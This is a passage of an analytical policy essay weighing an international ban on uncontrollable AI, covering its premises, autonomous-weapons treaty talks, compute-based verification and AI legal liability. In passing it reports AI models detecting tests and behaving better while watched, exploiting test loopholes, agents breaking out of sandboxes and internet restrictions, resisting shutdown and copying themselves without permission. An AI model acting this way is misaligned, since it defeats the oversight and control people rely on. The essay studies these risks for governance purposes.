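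Neither reason shows how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about the likelihood, although it could be extremely severe if it happened.

Supporters of a ban should also be careful with the word "catastrophic". The Panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but its first example is people misusing AI for things like cyberattacks, fraud and biotechnology. An AI system that follows a terrorist's instructions is under the terrorist's control, so a ban on uncontrollable systems would not cover it.

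It would also be hard to apply to one scenario in the Singapore document, in which people passively give up control. Suppose an electricity company lets AI agents run its grid and doesn't replace its engineers when they retire. Ten years later the off switch still works, but nobody could run the grid after using it. The harm could be vast and nearly irreversible, even though no system had disobeyed an order.

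These objections do not defeat the premise, which is only that the harm *could* be vast and irreversible. A plausible mechanism is enough to support that. Neither review provides the evidence supporters would need to show that such harm is likely.

### Whether anyone can show that a system is safe

The premise about proof of safety has the strongest support. The Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that no scientific guarantees exist that AI agents will follow instructions. Leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues add that models exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

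Outsiders are in an even worse position than developers. Companies design most of the safety tests, and although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

One objection is that a guarantee is too much to ask for, because a rule that required certainty would ban almost everything. Nobody can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash or that a medicine will never kill a patient. Safety standards for these technologies require good evidence rather than certainty, yet Volker Türk credited them in Geneva with earning people's trust, as UN News reported in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*

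Supporters can answer this objection with a weaker claim, that AI developers cannot yet provide the kind of evidence an aviation regulator accepts. The Panel makes a similar comparison, noting that without rigorous independent assessment like that in the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Even with better institutions, testing an AI system would differ from testing a medicine, because the system could detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends.

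Bryson disputes the premise for a different reason. She thinks calling AI opaque and unknowable helps people who don't want regulation, and she asked the UN to delete a sentence stating that the science of AI is at an early stage. She sees AI as a product and thinks regulators need to know how a company built and tested it.

She is right that ignorance can be a convenient excuse. OpenAI was not running its own monitoring tools on the tests in July, and any inspector could have asked about that. But records of careful work don't show how a model will behave in a situation nobody tried, and OpenAI had tested its enclosure too. LeCun's view of language models makes this problem harder, if anything. If the dangerous systems of the future have a different design, methods that developers have checked on today's models may not work on them.

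A ban might also prevent anyone from ever showing that a system is safe. The Panel describes promising methods for detecting hidden behaviour, such as reading a model's written reasoning or training a second program on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Researchers need working models to develop these methods. They could use weaker models and hope that the results apply to stronger ones, or the ban could exempt research on the strongest. But the Hugging Face intrusion started in a safety test, so a research exemption would allow some of the danger that the ban is meant to prevent.

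### Whether developers will hold back

The best evidence for the fourth premise is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

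A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers, and a rival that may be less careful builds the dangerous system anyway. The Panel describes the general pattern as a race to the bottom and notes that developers define their own risk thresholds, with no standard test or outside check. Bengio and colleagues report that when tests of several new models in 2025 could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, the companies added safeguards and released the models.

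Then the companies did hold back, several times in two months:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
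- Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
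- OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters carried the news in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions refute the strongest version of the premise, that developers never hold back. Anthropic paused some work six months after deleting its promise to pause, so whether a company has a written pledge seems to be a poor guide to how it will behave.

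These cases are weaker evidence that companies would hold back when it matters most. The training pauses followed incidents, so they could not have prevented a first disaster. The August pauses lasted weeks. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release as a product because of its own test results. But OpenAI had already built the model and was running it internally. The premise is about developing uncontrollable systems, so deciding not to sell one after building it is too late. The decision should reassure someone who favours a ban on release, as Stuart Russell does, much more than someone who favours a ban on development.

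Voluntary restraint is also less likely to hold when more companies must exercise it. Suppose six companies could build an uncontrollable system and each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is only 53%. They probably don't decide independently, since the same incidents frighten all of them, and that raises the chance. But a ban is aimed at the least cautious company, and restraint by OpenAI and Anthropic is little evidence of what that company will do.

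Some AI companies seem to doubt that individual restraint is enough. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination and global cooperation on the pace of AI, and Sam Altman agreed that companies "need to pace the frontier", ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and noted that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay could be taken as evidence that voluntary caution works, though Zuckerberg's disagreement with Amodei could also suggest why it might not last.

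### What waiting would cost

The last premise compares two quantities that nobody can measure well. António Guterres said that AI, used well, could be "the most powerful engine for development", as dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reported. If a ban delayed a cancer treatment by five years, the deaths of patients who could have been saved in that time would be as irreversible as deaths caused by a runaway system.

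The Panel gives some figures that help with the economic side. In a large survey of economists and other forecasters, the median forecast for growth in US productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI progress was rapid. If a ban cost a country that whole difference for five years, its output would end up about 4% lower. That is a lot of money, roughly the size of a bad recession, but it is recoverable. (The calculation is crude. The survey was not about bans, and other forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of ten.)

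A ban on uncontrollable systems should sacrifice fewer benefits than that, because many of AI's proven benefits come from systems that do one job. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, has more than three million users in research. Clinics in India have used AI to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease that causes blindness. Neither system could plausibly escape human control. The Panel also considers task-specific AI easier to govern in high-stakes settings.

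People could also get more out of existing models. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version that gave hints and step-by-step guidance improved it by 127%. In a later test, pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the guided version reduced this harm. The guided version did better because of its design, and a ban on new frontier systems would not prevent such improvements.

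But some benefits depend on the autonomy that worries the ban's supporters. Laboratories that run their own experiments have produced data on new materials more than ten times as fast as before, and requiring a scientist to approve each step would lose some of that speed. The benefits lost to a ban therefore depend on where it draws the line. A limit on computing power could forbid useful agents that are easy to control.

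Ressa instead argues that the benefits aren't guaranteed without a ban either. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) quotes her warning that humanity will fail to realise AI's promised gains if it stays on its present path. This weakens the objection that a ban would forfeit those gains, since they might not arrive anyway. But her warning supports governing AI better, which doesn't necessarily require a ban.

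Developing countries have particular reasons to worry about delay. Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, told UN News that they fear falling too far behind to ever catch up (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. A ban that let everyone keep what they have would preserve that ranking. If it also covered open-weight models, poorer countries would lose the kind of AI that suits them best, because they can adapt it to local languages, keep sensitive data within their borders and go on using it even if the developer stops offering it.

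The reply is that poorer countries also have more to lose from unsafe AI. The Panel found that the Global South is disproportionately exposed because it relies on foreign software and is less able to limit the damage when something goes wrong. These countries therefore have a reason to want an effective ban, but they are not obliged to accept one written by the United States and China. A treaty that also shared computing power or access to safe models would partly meet their objection.

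A ban could also be dangerous if it let a few developers continue. If governments licensed two companies to build the most powerful AI under strict supervision and forbade it to everyone else, the risk of an accident might fall. But the two companies and their supervisors would control a technology that nobody else could match or check, and a government that wanted to dominate its rivals or its own citizens would know whom to pressure. The Panel warns that the present concentration of AI could already enable "authoritarian capture". Bryson suspects that large companies want a single global jurisdiction modelled on the one in which they became too powerful.

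A ban without exceptions avoids creating licensed monopolies, but it forfeits more of AI's benefits, and its inspectors will need considerable power. Exceptions preserve more of the benefits but make the ban more dangerous. Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that power is already concentrating without one, since private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. They still have to show that their version would reduce this concentration, or at least not worsen it.

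### Present harms

Some critics accept that future systems may be dangerous but think a ban would distract governments from people AI is hurting now. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the UN Panel, told the Geneva meeting that the evidence of AI-linked violations against individuals and vulnerable groups was "much more compelling" than the evidence of benefits, according to UN News. The Panel estimates that people have made sexualised deepfakes from images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South. Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to suicides. Machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

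None of these systems escaped human control, so a ban on uncontrollable AI would not have helped any of the victims. If ministers and regulators spent the next five years negotiating one, they would have less time for laws that might help such victims.

The usual reply is that one set of red lines can cover both concerns. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) describes an early example, the Universal Guidelines, which prohibit secret profiling and social scoring and also contain a "Termination Obligation" for systems no longer under human control. Randolph and Rotenberg, who work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, start from fundamental rights and arrive at a duty to switch off runaway systems.

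That shows a drafter can fit both concerns into one document, but the objection was about time and money. Checking whether a police force scores citizens takes lawyers and access to government contracts, while checking whether an agent can escape its sandbox takes security engineers, whom most countries don't have. Some measures, such as incident reporting and the power to order a product off the market, would serve both purposes. But governments negotiating a joint list might agree to the easy items and drop the hard ones, which could include either camp's priorities.

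The objection is much stronger against a ban that takes up most of the world's attention for years than against adding a line on loss of control to a list that governments are already negotiating. It also doesn't show that the ban is wrong. A city that needs a better ambulance service may still need flood defences, and then has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Which premises the ban needs

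The argument can lose some of its premises and still support some kind of ban. If developers are reliably cautious, a ban is less necessary but would also impose little burden, because it would forbid something nobody was going to do. If someone found a way to show that a system was safe, a general halt on development would lose its justification, but Russell's rule would work better, since safe systems could pass and unsafe ones would not. How soon the danger arrives affects the urgency of a ban more than whether it is right, although a government that expects the danger in 2060 can reasonably wait for better evidence.

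The argument cannot do without some chance of escape, very severe harm if it happens, and a cost of waiting that is lower than the danger avoided. These three belong together. Let *p* be the probability that, without a ban, an uncontrollable system causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of that danger that the ban removes, and *C* everything the ban costs, including any new dangers it creates. The ban is worth having if

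*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the losses caused by the ban, and the ban would halve the danger. The ban is then worth having if *p* is above 0.2%, so a precautionary version of the argument easily succeeds even if loss of control is only possible and not probable. If the catastrophe would be only 20 times as bad, *p* has to exceed 10%, and a bare possibility is not enough to justify the ban.

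Much depends on *r*. A ban that only postpones the catastrophe by ten years removes very little of the danger unless people use those years to learn how to control AI.

A well-known weakness of the precautionary version is that if *L* is large enough, even a far-fetched possibility justifies a ban, and the same reasoning can be turned against the ban. An opponent could argue that governments must never adopt it because it might lead to a permanent world dictatorship or leave humanity without the AI it needs to stop a plague. Supporters therefore have to show that their possibility is better supported than its rivals. They can point to systems that resist shutdown in laboratories and to agents that broke out of a real test environment. This evidence is considerably stronger than a thought experiment, but it is far from enough to support a forecast.

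The Panel takes roughly this position in its September release. It neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable.

Bryson would still object that governments address *known* harms and that regulation may properly lag behind the technology. Product safety has often worked that way. Randolph and Rotenberg consider it admirably early that the United States banned lawn darts in 1988, after just a few deaths. But a regulator can wait for a few deaths only if the first accidents are small. That holds for most AI products, so Bryson's rule suits them, but it is a very bad fit for a system that nobody could ever bring back under control.

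Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too soon can entrench measures that don't work. If loss of control is only a possibility, the strongest case is therefore for a narrow ban that covers only systems that could cause irreversible harm, with a way to lift it as the evidence improves. Halting most advanced AI for several decades would have far greater downsides, so justifying it requires a much higher *p* or a catastrophe close to human extinction.

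## Whether a ban could be agreed, verified and enforced

The value of a ban depends partly on *r*, the share of the danger it removes. That share is close to zero if governments never agree on the ban, if nobody can tell who is breaking it, or if a country can break it without consequences. No government has yet tried to agree on, verify or enforce a ban on uncontrollable AI, so most of the evidence comes from weapons treaties.

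### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing one possible AI ban, on lethal autonomous weapons, since 2014. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of governmental experts, characterises these as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon.

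The CCW works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* notes that deals made this way tend to be only as strong as the least willing country will accept. The CCW members' 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

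Support for a treaty nevertheless grew quickly in 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, called on CCW members to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

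Three weeks later the CCW held its review conference in Geneva. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready by the end. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed.

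At the conference, which ended on 21 November, members told the expert group to write an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. They chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will meet for ten days a year and must also agree by consensus, so any opponent of a binding protocol can block it again in 2028.

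Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). She has a point, because the previous mandate, from 2023, only let the experts collect elements of a possible instrument, and now they have to write one. But this is little progress for three years' work, and António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

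### What carries over to uncontrollable AI

A ban on uncontrollable AI systems should be easier to agree than a treaty on autonomous weapons. Military powers resist a weapons treaty because they want such weapons and expect to control them, whereas an uncontrollable AI system is dangerous to its own developer.

The Geneva talks offer a partial test of this argument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes an unpredictable weapon as one whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not appear in the experts' final text. It should have been easy to agree on if armies simply dislike weapons they can't direct.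 In January some participants had already complained that agreed language on predictability and traceability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The reports don't identify who blocked the ban or why. One likely difficulty is that armies and the ICRC disagree about which weapons are unpredictable. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, gives the example of a munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. An officer could call this munition predictable because it does exactly what its designers intended, but the officer doesn't know where the radar will be, and it might be on a building that civilians also use.

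AI developers could have the same argument. Hardly any company will say that its own system is uncontrollable, so a company could support the ban in principle and insist that it applies to somebody else. Suppose two rival governments are each considering building a very powerful system. If both expect it to escape their control, neither gains by building it, and a treaty mainly reassures each that the other understands the danger. But if one government thinks it can keep control, the treaty would require it to give up what it sees as a decisive advantage. Agreement therefore depends heavily on convincing evidence about whether anyone can control such systems, which governments don't yet have.

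Incidents may change some minds. In Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, Gisel mentions recent tests in which AI agents went beyond the limits their creators had set, and asks people to imagine such agents inside a weapon. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that after the conference, the ICRC again cited AI's growing ability to operate outside the control of its developers and users.

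Definitions matter too, but agreeing on them may not be enough. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that states still had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing. By September 2026 the experts had agreed on a characterisation, which excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time. They had also agreed that people should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible, but the opponents of a binding treaty had not changed their position.

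The United States argues that international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, already provides the prohibitions that autonomous weapons need. A general who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is breaking existing law, whether or not the weapon contains AI. This argument works less well for civilian AI, because no comparable body of international law sets out what a company must do before training a model it might lose control of.

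Governments that want an AI treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating in the General Assembly or on their own, as some did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still helped, because each country that stops laying mines makes some fields safer. An AI treaty would achieve far less without the United States and China, so its supporters need the consent of at least those two governments, whatever the voting rules are.

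Requiring consensus doesn't always prevent a ban, either. In 1995 CCW members banned blinding laser weapons, which are often cited as a weapon that governments prohibited before anyone had used it in war. This precedent is encouraging for people who want to ban uncontrollable AI before a disaster. However, armies had plenty of other weapons and lost little by giving up blinding lasers, while companies and governments might lose far more under a broad AI ban.

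### What inspectors could see

If governments did agree to a ban, how easily each could tell whether the others were complying would depend on what the ban prohibited. Inspectors can check whether a product has gone on sale, but they cannot tell from outside a building whether the model inside ignores orders to shut down. Only a ban on large training runs would prohibit something that needs a lot of visible equipment.

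Scher and colleagues would find that equipment by combining several kinds of evidence:

- sales and shipping records, which work because few companies make advanced AI chips
- compulsory reports from chip owners
- electricity consumption and open-source intelligence, such as satellite images of data centres
- intelligence agencies
- "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a site because another country suspects it
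- whistleblowers

Inspectors inside a declared data centre have to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues think this would at first require continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the monitoring, so that fewer visits are needed. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder because the model produces huge numbers of attempts before learning from the results, and during that stage it looks much like a model serving customers. Access also creates a risk of espionage, which the drafters list among the plan's drawbacks.

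Algorithms are much harder to monitor, because a researcher might fit an important improvement in training methods into a short email. Inspectors also have little chance of spotting a small training run on ordinary-looking servers or a copy of a finished model on a portable drive. In these cases, the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If five people know, it is under 10%. Real employees don't decide independently, though, and a government can frighten the rest by imprisoning one whistleblower.

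### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP means in chips

The draft superintelligence agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in a common training format. The number of chip-seconds needed to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10⁹

or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips could do it in 29 days.

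A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at the 2025 price in the draft, which many companies and nearly any government could afford. With their servers and cooling, they might use 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,200 American homes. An inspector with only electricity data could easily miss that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 29 days would need 100,000 chips and about 150 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide. A low limit therefore forbids more of the dangerous runs, but inspectors have to rely more on knowing where individual chips are.

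Better algorithms make a ban harder to enforce each year. The draft relies on an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, so after two years developers need only a ninth as much.

| Years from now | Computing power for the same ability | Chip-days | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 28,900 | 29 days | 5 years |
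| 1 | 3.3×10²³ FLOP | 9,600 | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1×10²³ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 days | 7 months |
| 4 | 1.2×10²² FLOP | 360 | 9 hours | 3 weeks |

At first, 16 H100s, the most that the draft allows outside a monitored facility, are too slow to be worth worrying about. After four years, somebody could use them to train a system with the ability that the treaty was written to prevent, in less time than many people take for a summer holiday. (The drafters' own estimate, which puts a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 16 chips at two years rather than five, assumes that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work. On that assumption the problem arrives sooner.)

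In two years, a limit that stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow systems as capable as those that take 9×10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep forbidding the same level of ability, regulators would have to cut the limit to 1.1×10²³ FLOP by then, and to 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. The draft requires no approval below 10²² FLOP. Each cut would also forbid more harmless work and bring more universities and small firms under inspection.

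The threefold rate is an estimate, and the results depend heavily on it. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, developers would still need 44% of the original computing power after two years. If AI systems sped up AI research and the factor rose to ten, they would need 1%. If developers evade some of the draft's restrictions on research, a compute limit can still delay dangerous systems for some years, but not indefinitely.

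### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how much difference inspections can make. Members declare their stockpiles and certain factories, and inspectors based in The Hague visit them. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. They did less well with weapons that governments hid. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The convention also lets a member demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

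The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme for well over a decade. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet Western governments learned its true scale largely from scientists who defected, the first of them in 1989. This is a reason for caution about the whistleblower calculation above. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose commercial and military secrets, two objections that AI companies could also make today.

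The weapons themselves explain part of the difference. A useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a biological one can be grown from a small sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. In this respect, a large training run resembles a chemical weapons plant, while a copied model or a better algorithm resembles the biological sample. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous AI may become more like the biological case, so an inspection regime would probably work best in its first few years.

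Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than large training runs or chemical plants. Gisel points out that engineers can build autonomy into any type of weapon, including a missile or a bomb. Two missiles can therefore look identical even if only one selects its own targets, and an army could change one into the other with a software update.

### Sanctions, chip denial and market access

If inspectors caught a country carrying out a forbidden training run, the other members could impose sanctions such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. These can hurt a country that depends on trade, but they work slowly. North Korea has continued to develop nuclear weapons through two decades of UN sanctions. A 29-day training run could finish before diplomats had agreed on whom to sanction. Permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China, can also veto UN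 sanctions against themselves.

Denying a country chips can prevent a breach of the ban. The supply chain is unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company makes most of the leading chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. Scher and colleagues propose controlling exports of chips and the equipment for making them. But export controls don't affect chips a country already has, and a thousand would be enough for the run in the example. Long-term denial also gives a country a strong reason to build its own chip industry, as China has been doing since the United States restricted sales in 2022.

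PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's proposal for a third tool, which doesn't require the United States or China to agree first. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with EU members, would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies met common safety requirements, including compulsory testing before deployment and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to prepare a joint agenda, with red lines for frontier AI, before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

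The size of the combined market makes this plausible. If South Africa alone demanded an expensive audit, a company might stop selling there, but it could hardly abandon India, Japan and the whole EU at once. Making market access conditional on an audit also places the burden of proof on the company, as Stuart Russell's release ban does, because a company that refuses the audit can't sell in those markets. The governments can start with a few requirements and add others later.

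Market access gives governments power only over companies that want to sell something, not over a military laboratory or a secret state project. Like a release ban, market-access rules also wouldn't automatically cover systems that a company uses only internally. Governments could deal with this by auditing the developer as well as the product, and denying access to a company that runs dangerous tests at home. That would be much more intrusive, and the American government might retaliate on behalf of its companies.

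Each tool suits a different violator. Restricting market access should work best against a commercial developer, and denying chips should work best against a country that has few of them and no factories to make them. Sanctions can reach a wider range of governments but are weakest against the most powerful ones. None of the three looks sufficient against the United States or China. Their compliance would depend mainly on fear of the technology and on each government's ability to check that the other was also complying.

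Scher and colleagues also provide for disrupting a forbidden project as a last resort. Using force against a data centre would be extremely dangerous, especially if the evidence were as weak as unusual electricity use and a report from one frightened employee. A country that expected such an attack might hide its project better or hurry to finish it.

### Countries that stay outside

A treaty binds only the countries that join it. In May 2026, even the popular ban on blinding lasers had been joined by only 111 of the 128 members of its parent convention. 日本時事新聞 defends Japan's caution about a binding treaty on autonomous weapons on this ground, arguing that if the United States, China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, Japan would have to obey rules that did not cover its neighbours' weapons.

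Outsiders are an even bigger problem for a ban on uncontrollable AI. A country that gives up autonomous weapons at least removes the risk that its own will malfunction and kill people. But a single outsider could build an AI system that escapes control and harms members that obeyed every rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

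A country outside the agreement could also attract business from companies that wanted to avoid the limit. They could rent chips there over the internet without moving any employees. Members would have to control where chips go and also forbid their own companies from renting them this way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries a reason to join by barring members from selling certain chemicals to those that haven't. Under the draft, members would likewise refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and Scher and colleagues would add rewards for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join. That seems plausible for a country that buys all its chips abroad, but less so for one that can make its own or that regards both governments as enemies.

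Drafters also have to decide when the treaty takes effect. If it starts with whichever countries are willing, the first members accept limits that their rivals don't. Requiring every important country to ratify first would avoid this, but it would let any one of them delay the treaty indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and three decades later it is still not in force.

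## Who can answer in law for what an AI system does

A country can adopt the responsibility rule without waiting for its rivals, because its own courts can hold people and companies liable. But its lawmakers must decide who can answer for an AI system. In the earlier example, the patient whose scan came three months late could sue the clinic, the software firm or the company that built the model, but not the appointment system itself. Some scholars think the law should allow claims against such systems.

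### What it takes to bear legal responsibility

An opinion piece from the Future of Life Institute says the only fixed requirement for a legal person is that it can sue and be sued. Lawmakers can choose its other rights and duties one by one. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) traces this freedom back to Roman law, which let towns and religious bodies act as persons. More recently, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to protect it, not to make it liable for flood damage.

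To answer for harm, a defendant needs legal status, duties, assets of its own, somebody to conduct its defence, and something to lose, so that a penalty gives it a reason to behave differently. A company meets these conditions largely because of the people inside it. It has legal duties and a bank account separate from its owners' accounts. If somebody sues it, the directors hire a lawyer. A fine leaves less money for the shareholders, who may then replace the managers, and a prosecutor can also charge a director who personally broke the law. Baeyaert sees this human control as a basic difference between companies and AI systems.

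The wholesaler's purchasing agent from the earlier example would have trouble meeting most of these conditions. Parliament could impose duties on it, and its developer could train it to refuse unlawful orders. It could also hold money if the law allowed software to own a bank account and someone funded the account. But it would be hard to identify the defendant. The agent had started a copy of itself, and a court would have to decide whether the copy shared the agent's debts and whether an updated version inherited them. Companies avoid this problem because each has its own entry in a public register, but a copy that an agent started without permission probably would not be registered.

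Punishing an AI system is harder still, because a fine matters only if the system pursues something that money can help it get, and deleting one copy achieves little while another is running. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that a capable system whose goals differ from its owner's would already expect the owner to switch it off or retrain it. Threatening it with further penalties would therefore have little effect.

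A legislature could declare an AI system a legal person, but that wouldn't give the system money or a reason to fear a court. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

### The responsibility gap

The usual reason for considering AI personhood is that sometimes no human seems to be a fair defendant. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the best-known argument for this, long before today's language models. He had in mind machines that keep learning while they work, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. His argument goes roughly as follows:

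1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. An operator who follows the manual answers for the results, and the manufacturer answers if the machine doesn't work as specified.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, in response to surroundings that the programmer can't foresee. If it uses a neural network, the programmer can't even read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves.
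4. A machine that learns by trial and error on the job will make errors on the job. These are part of how it works and not a defect that better programming would remove.
5. Often nobody can supervise it, because it works too fast, has more information than its operator, or is useful precisely where no expert is available.
6. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

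Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks most people would not accept this, because simpler programs can't handle tasks like traffic control and automated medical diagnosis.

One of his examples is an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the apartment and injures a small child. Sony never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on.

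The third premise still holds, since developers of large language models can't directly read what their models have learned either. The fifth is weaker, because a company may have monitoring and not use it, as in OpenAI's July tests. A company that could have supervised a system and didn't is much easier to hold liable than Matthias's lift manufacturer.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

The main reply to Matthias is that people can control whether a machine runs even if they can't control what it does next. The parents could not have predicted the gallop, but they could decide whether to leave a learning robot loose near a small child, and Sony could decide whether to sell one. Many legal systems already treat dangerous animals this way. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, even if they couldn't have predicted the attack.

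Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* adaptive lifts without a proper warning. He calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He also thinks statistics don't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But a failure rate is enough for a building's owner to decide whether to install the lift and how much insurance to buy.

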